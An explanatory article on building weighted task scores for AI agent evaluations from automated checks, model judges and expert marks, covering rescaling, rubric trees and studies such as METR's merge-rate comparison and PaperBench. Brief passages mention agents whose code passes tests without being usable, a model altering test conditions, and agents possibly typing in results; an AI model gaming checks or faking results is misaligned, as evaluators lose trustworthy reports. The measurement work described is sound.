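# Combining automated checks, model judgments and human marks into one weighted task score

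## What a combined task score is

A combined task score is a single number that merges several separate gradings of one piece of work. Such scores have become common in AI evaluation because the tasks have changed. A test question with one known answer needs only one comparison, but many evaluations now give an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and works through many steps) assignments an employer might give, such as building a financial model or writing a recommendation to a board. Evaluators may then run programmed tests on the result, have another language model grade it against written requirements, and ask a human expert for marks. To rank systems or decide whether one is good enough to use, they usually want one figure, which they usually calculate as a weighted average.

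Teams commonly grade agents with a mix of methods. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of teams that run agents, 74% of respondents relied on human checks, 52% on model judges and 42% on rule-based methods, and 39% combined model judges with human checks. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes code-based, model-based and human graders as the three types that agent evaluations typically combine.

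### One memo, three ways to grade it

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, built a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) from 70 management-consulting assignments. In one, the client is a fashion company that ships goods from Shenzhen to Rotterdam. It can sign a fixed annual contract with a carrier, or buy space on the spot market and pay a fuel surcharge. The agent gets a table of shipping volumes, a table of carrier rates and a policy document, and must deliver a memo with five figures and a decision.

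The client ships 4,500 container units a year. Under the contract, these cost $2,200 each, or $9.9 million in total. On the spot market, they cost $1,100 each, or $4.95 million, plus the price of 8,100 tons of fuel. The policy document contains an internal placeholder of $400 a ton for fuel, but an exception in the policy requires the live market price instead. With the placeholder, the spot market appears cheaper, at $8.19 million. At $620 a ton, the live price that Asthana and colleagues assume, it comes to $9.972 million, which makes the fixed contract $72,000 cheaper.

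Much of this suits an automated check, a programmed test that gives the same verdict every time on the same output. A few lines of code can compare the contract cost with $9,900,000 and search the memo for the exact sentence that states the decision. But such a check covers only the answers its author foresaw. Asthana and colleagues put the live fuel price at roughly $600 to $650 a ton, but the spot market is cheaper below about $611. An agent that found a genuine quote of $605 and correctly recommended the spot market would fail a check for the opposite sentence. Open-ended wording causes this problem more often. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, a language model grades 90 of the 100 tasks because string matching is often too brittle for free-form answers.

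Suppose the agent also hands over the spreadsheet behind the memo. The checker used in *RubricCraft*'s (2026) experiments passes a workbook only if every target cell matches a reference workbook and at least 99.8% of the cells that should have stayed the same are unchanged. On most tasks it compares only values, so it can pass a workbook that a colleague couldn't follow. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 assets too many when it purchased Lehman Brothers assets in 2008. The paper's benchmark has 129 requirements for a good financial workbook. Fixed rules check 20 of them, including whether the final figures are correct, and a language model checks the other 109, such as whether the row labels are clear and descriptive.

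A language model that grades an output against written criteria is called a model judge. It can accept different wordings and layouts, and it makes long lists of requirements affordable to check. The 200 professional tasks in *MKA* (2026) have 14,284 requirements, about 71 per task, and few teams could pay experts to check that many for every system they test. But model judges make mistakes. In *ShellBench*, human annotators regraded a sample of the judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts, and the judge matched the human consensus on 250 of 278, or 89.9%.

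That leaves the question a client would ask first, which is whether the memo is any use. Asthana and colleagues put it to former consultants, who marked every response from 0 to 3 on five qualities. One of the five is whether the output is a usable deliverable, and the top mark goes to something the client could take as it stands. (The consultants also recorded the pass or fail of the definite checks, about 15 per task. This benchmark has no model judge.)

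The best evidence that such a judgment adds something to programmed tests comes from software. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. That figure already allows for noise in expert marks, which was considerable, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged. The result is weak evidence about what current agents can do, because the agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise after feedback, as a human contributor would. It is much better evidence that a change can pass the tests without being usable.

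### The terms and the formula

Each way of grading the work is a sub-evaluation, and the number it gives is a sub-score. Evaluators normally rescale sub-scores to between 0 and 1. The sub-score for the automated checks might be the share of checks passed, and the sub-score for the expert might be the expert's mark divided by the highest possible mark.

A criterion is one requirement that a grader assesses on its own. A rubric is the list or tree of criteria for a task, together with their weights or points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational measurement. It separates analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality, from atomic ones, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. The literature uses these terms loosely. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "rubric"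 for a single requirement, so its 4,014 "rubrics" are criteria in the more usual sense.

The total score S merges the sub-scores x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Each has a declared weight w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the number by which the published formula multiplies it:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1.

Because no weight is negative, raising one sub-score can never lower the total. Because the weights also sum to 1, the total always lies between the lowest and highest sub-scores, so it stays on the same scale from 0 to 1. The weights also determine how much of a gain in one sub-score is needed to offset a loss in another. If the checks have a weight of 0.5 and the expert's mark has a weight of 0.2, a drop of 0.10 in the checks' score lowers the total by 0.05, and the expert's mark must rise by 0.25 to offset it.

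Published evaluations use this formula with little change. For tasks that mix definite and open-ended requirements, *OmniStepBench* (2026) adds the automated score times one weight to the judge score times another. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a tool, which the company is now retiring, that lets developers write the formula themselves. One of its examples gives half the score for calling the right software function and half for passing it the right arguments. Asthana and colleagues give half the weight to the share of checks passed and half to the average expert mark. They call this equal split "a defensible default", a phrase that also fairly describes many published weights. In their evaluation, OpenAI's o3-deep-research passed 60.2% of its checks on average and earned a mean mark of 1.89 out of 3, which is 0.63 after rescaling, so its total is about 0.62. Evaluators usually start with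 the weighted average and often add a gate, which is a rule that sets the total to zero or fails the work when a stated condition is not met.

### Two systems and one set of weights

Suppose two systems, A and B, do the same task, and three sub-evaluations grade the results. Domain experts have given the automated checks a weight of 0.5, the model judge 0.3 and the human expert 0.2.

| Sub-evaluation | Declared weight | A's sub-score | B's sub-score | Contribution to A's total | Contribution to B's total |
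|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| Model judge | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.180 | 0.225 |
| Human expert | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| Total score | 1.0 | | | 0.730 | 0.715 |

A's combined score is 0.015 higher than B's. The checks put A ahead by 0.100, but the judge's criteria reduce that lead by 0.045 and the expert's mark reduces it by another 0.040. A leaderboard would show only that A ranks above B. From the sub-scores, a reader would see that A gets more of the figures right, while B's work is more complete on the written criteria and more useful to the expert, and might reasonably prefer B. Shifting a modest amount of weight from the checks to the expert's mark would put B ahead.

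For some pairs of systems, the choice of weights cannot reverse the order. In the consulting benchmark, o3-deep-research beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on both layers, with 60.2% of checks passed against 48.6% and a mean mark of 1.89 against 1.55, so no set of non-negative weights on those two averages can put Claude Opus 4.6 in front. A and B each lead on some component, so their order depends on the weights. That order tells a buyer something about the systems only if the weights are based on something relevant, such as how much more a wrong figure costs the client than a memo that needs rewriting. If the experts picked 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 because the numbers looked sensible, A's lead of 0.015 mostly reflects the experts' choice of weights.

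Combining different measures into one score is a much older problem than AI. Examination boards add up marks from different kinds of papers, and statisticians merge indicators of health, schooling and income into indices that rank countries. Decision analysts have studied the same formula since the 1950s as the weighted sum model, a way to choose among options that differ on several criteria. They warn that the inputs must share a unit before they are added. These fields developed most of the theory of how weights affect a combined score.

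### Combining within a task and averaging over tasks

A benchmark has many tasks, so a second calculation normally combines the task scores, and it may use its own weights. Wang and colleagues write both steps in one formula. Within a task, the model judge passes or fails each criterion, and the task's score is the total weight of the passed criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 and a response meets the first two, it scores 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. The benchmark score is then the unweighted average over 203 tasks. Every task counts the same however many criteria it has, so a criterion in a task with ten equally weighted criteria affects the benchmark score twice as much as one in a task with twenty.

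Weights within a task set the relative importance of different qualities of one piece of work, such as correct figures and clear presentation. Weights across tasks set the relative importance of different kinds of work, or simply reflect how many questions there are of each kind. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice, weights its three types of task 2:5:3 to reflect the number of questions in each. The second type therefore has a weight of 0.5, the same as the automated checks have for A and B, but here the weight is based on the number of questions and not on how much a grading method is trusted.

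*SQBench* (Sun, 2026) uses weights both within tasks and across task categories. Of its 220 tasks, 113 rely on automated checks alone and 107 involve a model judge. Where a task uses both, Sun fixed the weights in advance. The headline score then weights basic skills at 0.2, composite workflows at 0.6 and business scenarios at 0.2. On that score, MiMo-V2.5-Pro beats Gemini 3.5 Flash, 44.0% to 40.5%. If all 220 tasks count equally, Gemini 3.5 Flash wins, 39.5% to 34.5%, with the same grade on every task. The weights within tasks don't affect either figure, because a task passes only if its functional score is exactly 1 and the agent has incurred no penalty, and a weighted average with positive weights reaches 1 only when every sub-score is 1.

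The order of the two steps makes no difference in one common case, when every task has the same sub-evaluations with the same weights and no gate changes a score. The average of the total scores then equals the weighted average of the average sub-scores. The sub-scores of A and B could therefore come from one memo or be averages over several hundred, and the totals would still be 0.730 and 0.715. When weights differ from task to task, a system's average sub-scores no longer determine its final score, because that score also depends on which tasks the system did well on.

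## Turning checks, model judgments and human marks into comparable sub-scores

The formula adds system A's 0.90 from the automated checks, 0.60 from the model judge and 0.50 from the human marks as if they were amounts of the same thing. Suppose A passed 9 of 10 checks and met 12 of the judge's 20 criteria, and two consultants, each marking five qualities from 0 to 3, gave it 15 of a possible 30 points. These fractions are hard to compare because a passed check, a met criterion and a point from a consultant are different units.

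### Counting passed checks

An automated check compares the agent's files, or the state of some software after the agent has finished, with what the check's author specified. It returns 1 or 0, and the sub-score is usually the share of checks passed. Anthropic recommends this kind of partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails at the start.

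The fraction of checks passed depends on which checks the author wrote. For *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style workflows, a language model drafted the checks and human annotators reviewed them. Of its 1,257 checks on 200 tasks, 38% test whether an output exists in the right place, 37% whether it has the required content, and 18% whether its format is valid. An agent that only saved files in the right places would pass more than a third of the checks, whatever the files contained. The benchmark counts a task as complete only when every check passes, which is a safer measure of success than the fraction.

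Grouping the checks also changes the task score. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation that sorts its programmed checks into evidence the agent retrieved, outputs it produced and constraints it obeyed. Each group gets a score from 0 to 1, and the task score is the average of these and the model judge's scores. If a task requires one piece of evidence and four outputs, and items count equally within a group, missing the evidence lowers the task score as much as missing all four outputs.

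A faulty check gives the same wrong verdict every time. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because a check that expected 96.124991… rejected the answer 96.12. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up.

### Turning a judge's verdicts into a number

A model judge receives the agent's output and a rubric, sometimes with a reference answer. It returns either a verdict on each criterion or one mark for the whole output. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, a single call to the judge covers the entire rubric. The judge lists the items that the agent's brief fails, with a quotation as evidence for each, and every unlisted item passes. The base score is the unweighted fraction of items passed. This keeps the cost of judging low, but the brief gets credit for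 any requirement the judge overlooks.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a software framework that calls the judge model separately for each criterion, so that a good impression on one is less likely to affect the next. The judge can also report that it cannot assess a criterion, and the evaluator must then decide how to score that criterion. Suppose the judge finds that A meets 12 of 20 criteria and can't assess 2 others. A's sub-score is 12/20, or 0.60, if the evaluator counts those two as zero, and 12/18, or 0.67, if the evaluator leaves them out.

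The level of the score also depends on the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade the same reports from three research agents, using 931 expert-written criteria for 65 questions. OpenAI's agent scored 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash. Both judges ranked the three agents in the same order. But when the judge's score is added to other sub-scores, its level also affects the total.

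### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

Many evaluators assume that a judge grades better when it answers smaller questions. Anthropic suggests a separate judge for each dimension of quality, and Rao and Callison-Burch made separate calls by default. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND (2026) tested whether more elaborate methods bring a model's marks closer to those of human experts.

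They used four sets of work that experts had already graded:

- 235 school essays, marked from 1 to 6
- 596 model responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 by adding up three people's grades
- 48 answers to specialised biology questions, graded against lists of 1 to 22 items
- 70 attempts by AI agents to obtain a DNA sequence through a supplier's software, marked from 0 to 6

Five models served as judges. The measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's mark and the experts' mark, rescaled to make the four sets comparable. An error of 0.10 is roughly a tenth of the marking scale. The results for GPT-4.1 follow, with a dash where there is no result.

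| Method | Procedure | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | One call with the whole rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | One yes-or-no call per item, then a sum | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | A model splits the rubric into a weighted tree | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
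| Prompt optimisation | Software adjusts the prompt to fit synthetic examples | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric had the lowest error, or close to it, in every column. Most of the differences on the essays and biology answers were well within the margin of error, but on harmful requests the elaborate methods had much higher error than the single rubric.

Dev and colleagues report that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points against baseline graders. The baselines were weaker models that used the same single-rubric prompt, so the reduction measures the benefit of a better judge model. The evidence about methods is in the table.

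Splitting the rubric seemed to help weaker judges. On the biology answers, grading item by item reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse with this method. The researchers suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. All five judges are now old, and the study left out reasoning models, so the point at which splitting stops helping has probably changed.

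The poor results for criteria decomposition are weaker evidence against splitting than they look. An algorithm fitted the tree's weights to 85 synthetic examples, and Dev and colleagues think the method overfitted to them. The experts also gave each essay one overall mark, which may be easier to reproduce for a judge that does the same. However, a 2026 study by Zhang, cited by Chen and colleagues, gives the result some separate support. In that study, judges that graded the whole answer did better on tasks requiring completeness, because a judge that looks at one small item at a time can miss what the answer leaves out. Unlike a single mark, a list of verdicts still shows a developer which requirement failed.

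In a small pilot, the RAND team also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants marked 47 essays each, with an average error of about 16%, and the model's error was 3 percentage points lower. On biology, the model's 1.5-point advantage over three research assistants was not statistically significant. The model cost less than a thousandth as much.

### Marks from an expert

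A human expert reads the work and picks a level on a scale. An anchored scale describes each level in words, so that two experts are more likely to mean the same thing by a 2. In the consulting benchmark, Asthana and colleagues define 0 as absent or seriously flawed, 1 as poor, 2 as adequate and 3 as excellent, and describe the levels separately for each quality. For example, a 0 for data integrity means the response made up or seriously misstated something, and a 3 for analytical rigour means the agent showed its steps and they were correct.

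Five marks from one expert give less information than five independent marks would. Across the benchmark, the average correlation between the five qualities was about 0.60. Memos with good analysis may also tend to have good data and a clear focus, but an expert who likes a memo may also mark it up on everything. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The wording of the question also affects a human sub-score. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, but they rated the changes about 90% of the way to being ready to merge, on average. Either figure could serve as the sub-score.

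### The same code under tests and under review

Different graders may measure different qualities, so a system that does well with one may do badly with another, and choosing among them may involve more than cost. Two METR studies tested this on software. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time (± 19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none could be added to the project as it stood.

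Only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting problems, and one still had a fault in its core function. All 11 that failed the tests had a faulty core function, but their other problems were only slightly more common than among the four that passed. Passing the tests was therefore good evidence that the code worked, but almost no evidence that it was documented. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the average time the tasks took the original developers.

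That study is very small, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. METR addressed both problems in its 2026 follow-up with project maintainers, which covered five models, 95 issues in three projects and 47 human-written changes. The maintainers didn't know which changes were human-written. On average, the share of the models' changes that passed the automated tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers would have merged. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the problem. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

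The study could also have underestimated the agents' merge rate. Maintainers reviewed only code that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected, even if the tests had failed good code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives an example from the same benchmark in which the tests require a function with a particular name, so many valid solutions fail. METR looked for such cases in a small sample and found one in 27 issues. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results, so faulty tests probably explain little of the gap.

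Tests and reviewers respond to different faults, so adding their sub-scores mixes different qualities in proportions the evaluator chooses. The total therefore can't be a better estimate of one shared quality.

### Three ways to rescale a sub-score

Before adding the sub-scores, the evaluator has to put them on a common scale. When a scale starts at 0, the simplest method is to divide by the highest possible value. The RAND essays are marked from 1 to 6, so the evaluator has to subtract the lowest possible mark first, which makes the sub-score (mark − 1)/5. The worst possible essay then gets 0, and a mark of 4 becomes 0.60. Dividing by 6 would give them 0.17 and 0.67.

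Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest values that the compared systems actually obtained:

x′ = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The worst system on each component gets 0 and the best gets 1. Standardising subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A standardised score is the number of standard deviations a system's result is above or below the average, so it can be negative and has no fixed upper limit.

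Suppose a third system, C, scores 0.40 on the checks, 0.50 from the judge and 0.20 from the expert. The weights remain 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After min-max scaling, A gets 1 on the checks, 0.4 from the judge and 0.6 from the expert, while B gets 0.6, 1 and 1. A's total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.74, and B's is 0.80.

| Rescaling method | A's total | B's total | C's total |
|---|---|---|---|
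| Divide by the highest possible value | 0.730 | 0.715 | 0.390 |
| Min-max scaling | 0.740 | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| Standardising | 0.55 | 0.70 | −1.25 |

B overtakes A although nobody changed a weight or regraded any work. The judge's scores for the three systems span only 0.25, while the checks' scores span 0.50. Min-max scaling stretches both to a full 1, so it multiplies differences between the judge's scores by four and differences between the checks' scores by only two. Since the judge preferred B, B benefits. (Unequal spread affects influence even without rescaling.)

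Both methods also make A's and B's totals depend on C's results, which should not matter to a buyer choosing between A and B. If C had scored 0.10 with the judge and 0 with the expert, min-max scaling would put A ahead of B again, 0.874 to 0.800. When a scale has fixed ends, as all three do here, it is better to use those ends, because adding another system then leaves the existing totals unchanged. Min-max scaling and standardising are more useful for quantities with no natural maximum, such as cost or running time.

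METR's follow-up used another method, dividing the models' merge rate by the 68% that human-written code achieved, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets 50%. This reduced the gap between tests and maintainers from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. The raw figure compares the tests with the maintainers' actual decisions. The adjusted figure is better for comparing AI code with accepted human code, because it accounts for maintainers also rejecting much of the human code. However, the human baseline comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error leave out its uncertainty.

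### Equal scores and equal steps

Rescaling gives the checks and the expert's marks the same limits, but it can't make the scores between those limits mean the same thing. System B, for example, scored 0.70 on both. On the checks, this means that B failed 3 out of 10. If those 3 concern the layout of the memo, the client may not mind, but if one is the fuel price, the recommendation may be wrong. From the expert, 0.70 means an average mark of 2.1 out of 3, slightly above "adequate".

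An evaluator can test whether a score rises with quality as intended. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark from the company Cognition in which each task's author must write four solutions of different quality, aimed at scores spread between 0 and 100%. If a mediocre solution scores near the top, the author knows that the rubric needs work. Scoring the same examples with every grader would show how a 0.70 from one compares with a 0.70 from another.

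Another problem is that expert marks are ordinal, meaning they rank work but don't fix the distance between levels. Dividing by 3 turns the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. This assumes that the steps from seriously flawed to poor, from poor to adequate, and from adequate to excellent are all worth the same. A client who can use adequate work but not poor work might well value the middle step more than the others.

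Suppose one memo gets two marks of 2 on a scale of 0 to 3, and another gets a 3 and a 1. If the four levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, both memos average 0.67. If the levels are worth 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, the first memo scores higher, 0.80 to 0.60. If they are worth 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which rewards excellence, the second memo scores higher, 0.55 to 0.40. All three sets of values preserve the order of the marks, and we can't choose among them from the marks alone.

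Rao and Callison-Burch require the rubric's author to assign a value from 0 to 1 to each level. The values may still be wrong, but readers can see them and object. The same score can also mean different things on scales that look alike. Dividing by 3 turns a 2 out of 3 into 0.67 on both the RAND scale for harmful requests and the consulting benchmark's scale, but the RAND score is a sum of three people's grades, while the consulting score is one expert's opinion that the work is adequate.

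### Which grader gets which criterion

Most designers begin with what a program can verify. Anthropic advises developers to use code-based graders where possible and model-based graders where necessary, with people providing occasional validation. *OmniStepBench* applies a similar rule to whole tasks. Programs score the 125 tasks whose answers or files they can verify, a judge scores the 73 open-ended tasks, and the 35 tasks with both kinds of requirement get a weighted mix of the two scores.

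Lu and colleagues choose a grader for each criterion. Ordinary tests check whether the code behaves correctly, and shell commands check whether it still builds and follows the project's formatting rules. A model grades readability and adherence to the project's conventions. Some criteria that seem to need judgment can be checked by a program. For instance, the benchmark checks the quality of an agent's own tests by running them on the original, broken code, where they should fail.

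Other criteria need both a program and a model. When a valid solution uses a different function name from the tests, a model adapts the tests or the code, and the tests then run as usual. This deals with the fault that OpenAI found, but it also lets a model alter the conditions of the test.

A criterion that is hard to check with code should go to a model only if the model agrees well enough with human experts. *MA-Bench* accepted a judge only if it agreed with the majority of experts at least as well as the experts agreed with one another. On 190 verdicts graded by four expert planners, the chosen judge's chance-corrected agreement with the majority was 0.54, while the planners' average agreement with one another was 0.43. If no model passes such a test, people should grade the criterion, or the evaluator should rewrite it until graders can agree on it.

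The assignment also affects how much a criterion counts. With A and B, 10 checks share a weight of 0.5, and the judge's 20 criteria share 0.3. A criterion scored by the judge, such as "the memo gives the date of the fuel quote", is worth 0.015 of the total. If a programmer turns it into an automated check, it becomes one of 11 checks and is worth about 0.045, three times as much, although the date is no more important to the client.

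## Weighted averages and weighted trees

Moving the fuel-quote criterion from the judge to the checks tripled its weight, because the experts had weighted the graders rather than the requirements. Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing weights for each task, or by arranging the requirements in a tree and weighting each branch. Both methods use only weighted averages, but they can produce different totals from the same verdicts.

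### Blending two scores

The simplest blend has two parts, like the mix of automated and judge scores on the hybrid tasks in *OmniStepBench*. Its developers fix the two weights, which add up to 1, when they build each task, so they can't adjust them later to suit a particular model. Each half can itself be a weighted average. On multi-step tasks the developers weight the programmed checks by operational importance, and the judge's criteria have weights of their own. (A later audit can reset an unsupported score to zero.)

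Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, derive the blend from the content of each task. Their benchmark tests assistants that operate a phone. An agent told only to order lunch has to work out the user's preferred app, diet and budget from a log of past activity, or by asking a simulated user. A program checks facts such as whether the order exists, and a judge grades how well the choice suits the user. The score is

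S = λ × S_rule + (1 − λ) × S_judge.

On fully deterministic tasks λ is 1, and on purely semantic ones it is 0. On personalised tasks that use both graders, the judge's weight grows with the share of requirements that depend on the user's preferences. (The paper's wording ties λ to that share, which would shrink the judge's weight as the share grows, but its stated aim is to give the judge more weight on such tasks.) For example, if three of a lunch task's five requirements depend on preferences, the judge's weight is 0.6. An agent that gets 1 from the program and 0.5 from the judge then scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. If only one requirement depended on preferences, the same sub-scores would give 0.90.

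Weights in proportion to the number of requirements have a convenient property when both sub-scores are plain fractions. If an output meets p of the program's m requirements and q of the judge's n, then

[m/(m + n)] × (p/m) + [n/(m + n)] × (q/n) = (p + q)/(m + n).

The blend equals the share of all requirements met, so it doesn't matter which grader handles which requirement. System A passed 9 of 10 checks and met 12 of the judge's 20 criteria, while B passed 7 checks and met 15 criteria. Without the expert's marks, A would score 21/30, or 0.70, and B would score 22/30, or 0.73. B leads because counting requirements gives the judge twice the weight of the checks. The domain experts' 5-to-3 weighting of the checks over the judge would put A ahead on these two components.

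A weakness of counting is that it gives every requirement equal weight, so an author who splits one requirement into three triples its weight without meaning to.

### A tree of requirements

In a tree, an author can split a requirement into details without making it more important. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a large example built by OpenAI researchers, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent can't use the original code and has to write its own, along with a script that regenerates the paper's results. The evaluators run that script on a fresh machine, which helps them tell reproduced results from numbers that the agent typed in. A model judge then grades the submission against a rubric hidden from the agent.

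Each rubric is a tree whose top requirement is that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. This requirement is divided into the separate contributions and then their components, down to requirements that an expert who knows the paper could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these lowest requirements, called leaves. The judge scores each leaf 1 or 0. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the top score is the total for the paper.

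There are three types of leaf:

- Code Development: the source code appears to implement some part of the method correctly.
- Execution: a particular step, such as evaluating a model on every dataset in a table, actually ran when the evaluators ran the script.
- Result Match: the output contains evidence of a particular finding, for example that removing one component lowers accuracy.

The judge sees different files for each type. For Code Development it sees the source code but not the output, and for Result Match the reverse. Matching every result would be enough to replicate a paper, so the other two types are there to give partial credit, for example to an agent that writes correct code for an experiment but never runs it. Result Match accounts for only 566 of the leaves, or 7%, while Execution accounts for 49% and Code Development for 44%. These percentages don't show how much each type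 counts toward the score, which depends on the weights.

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, which then went through several rounds of internal review. One of the paper's original authors checked it under a formal agreement, often over several rounds of feedback. The process took many tens of hours per paper. The team weighted every node by hand against its siblings (the other children of the same parent), by importance, not difficulty. In one rubric, the branch for implementing the paper's methods has a weight of 3. Only the ratios between siblings matter, so weights of 3 and 1 have the same effect as 6 and 2.

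A paper's author is well placed to judge which results matter most, but the published account of this process gives no separate method for choosing the weights. Because the process involved only one author per paper, there is no way to tell how far a second would have agreed. Starace and colleagues write that many other versions of the rubrics would be no less valid. *PentestJudge* (2025), which grades how AI agents conduct penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), uses the same kind of tree and also leaves the weights to the rubric designers' discretion.

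### How much one leaf counts

To find a leaf's weight in the total, divide the weight of each node on its path by the combined weight of that node and its siblings, then multiply the results:

W(leaf) = (w₁/Σ₁) × (w₂/Σ₂) × … × (w_d/Σ_d)

Here w₁ is the weight of the first node below the top, w_d is the weight of the leaf, and each Σ is the sum of the weights of that node and its siblings. These products add up to 1 over all the leaves. Any weighted tree therefore gives the same total as a flat list of its leaves with these products as weights. The tree just makes the weights easier to choose, since an author compares a few siblings at a time instead of several hundred leaves at once.

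Suppose eight of the ten automated checks on the shipping memo concern the figures and two concern the recommendation. In a single list, they share the weight of 0.5 equally, so each check has a weight of 0.05. If the programmer instead splits them by subject into two branches of equal weight, each check on the figures has a weight of 0.5 × 1/2 × 1/8, or about 0.031, and each check on the recommendation has a weight of 0.5 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.125. Suppose also that A's only failed check concerns the recommendation, while B's three failed checks all concern the figures.

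| | One list of ten checks | Two equal branches |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a check on the figures | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| Weight of a check on the recommendation | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| A's sub-score for the checks | 0.900 | 0.750 |
| B's sub-score for the checks | 0.700 | 0.813 |
| A's total | 0.730 | 0.655 |
| B's total | 0.715 | 0.771 |

B now leads by 0.116, although every verdict and all three declared weights are unchanged. The two branches are an improvement only if a fault in the recommendation harms the client about four times as much as a wrong figure.

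Adding a node to the tree reduces the weight of its siblings. If the programmer writes two more checks on the figures, the weight of each existing check in that branch drops from 0.031 to 0.025, but the checks on the recommendation stay at 0.125. In a single list, all twelve checks would have a weight of 0.042, including the two on the recommendation. If the programmer adds a third branch of equal weight for the memo's sources, every existing check loses a third of its weight.

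The tree can also avoid the problem with the fuel quote. If the top branches are subjects, such as costs and presentation, rather than graders, a requirement can keep its place, and therefore its weight, when a program takes over checking it from the judge.

It is less clear that trees improve scores on average. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the leaves and verdicts fixed and changed only how they were combined. In the flat version, a model rated the importance of each leaf from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided each rating by the sum of the ratings. Neither the tree nor an additional weighting scheme brought consistent gains, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. This is good evidence that the tree shape alone is unlikely to help much, but a change that makes no difference on average can still reverse the order of two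 systems with scores as close as those of A and B.

A weighted tree is built from averages, so enough success in minor branches can also outweigh failure in a vital one. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) describes a tree with gates, in which some nodes are critical and others only contribute to the average.

### What happens without two of the leaf types

Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version of their benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge grades only the Code Development leaves and nobody runs the code. It needs no graphics processor, and grading a submission costs about $10 instead of $66. With the same agent software, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full benchmark, so leaving out the other two types of leaf raised its score by 19 percentage points. One would expect this if o1 often wrote plausible code that didn't run or didn't reproduce the result.

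Removing leaves also shifts weight. If a parent has three equally weighted leaves, one of each type, removing the other two raises the Code Development leaf from a third of the parent's score to all of it. A branch with no Code Development leaf disappears, and its weight passes to its siblings. The effect differs greatly between papers. The rubric for a paper on training physics-informed neural networks keeps 126 of its 1,963 leaves (6%), while the rubric for a paper on what language models forget keeps 872 of 921 (95%).

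The cheaper Code-Dev score also predicts the full score poorly. For o1, the two had a correlation of 0.48, so the Code-Dev score accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the full score. The researchers recommend it as a preliminary and noisy indication.

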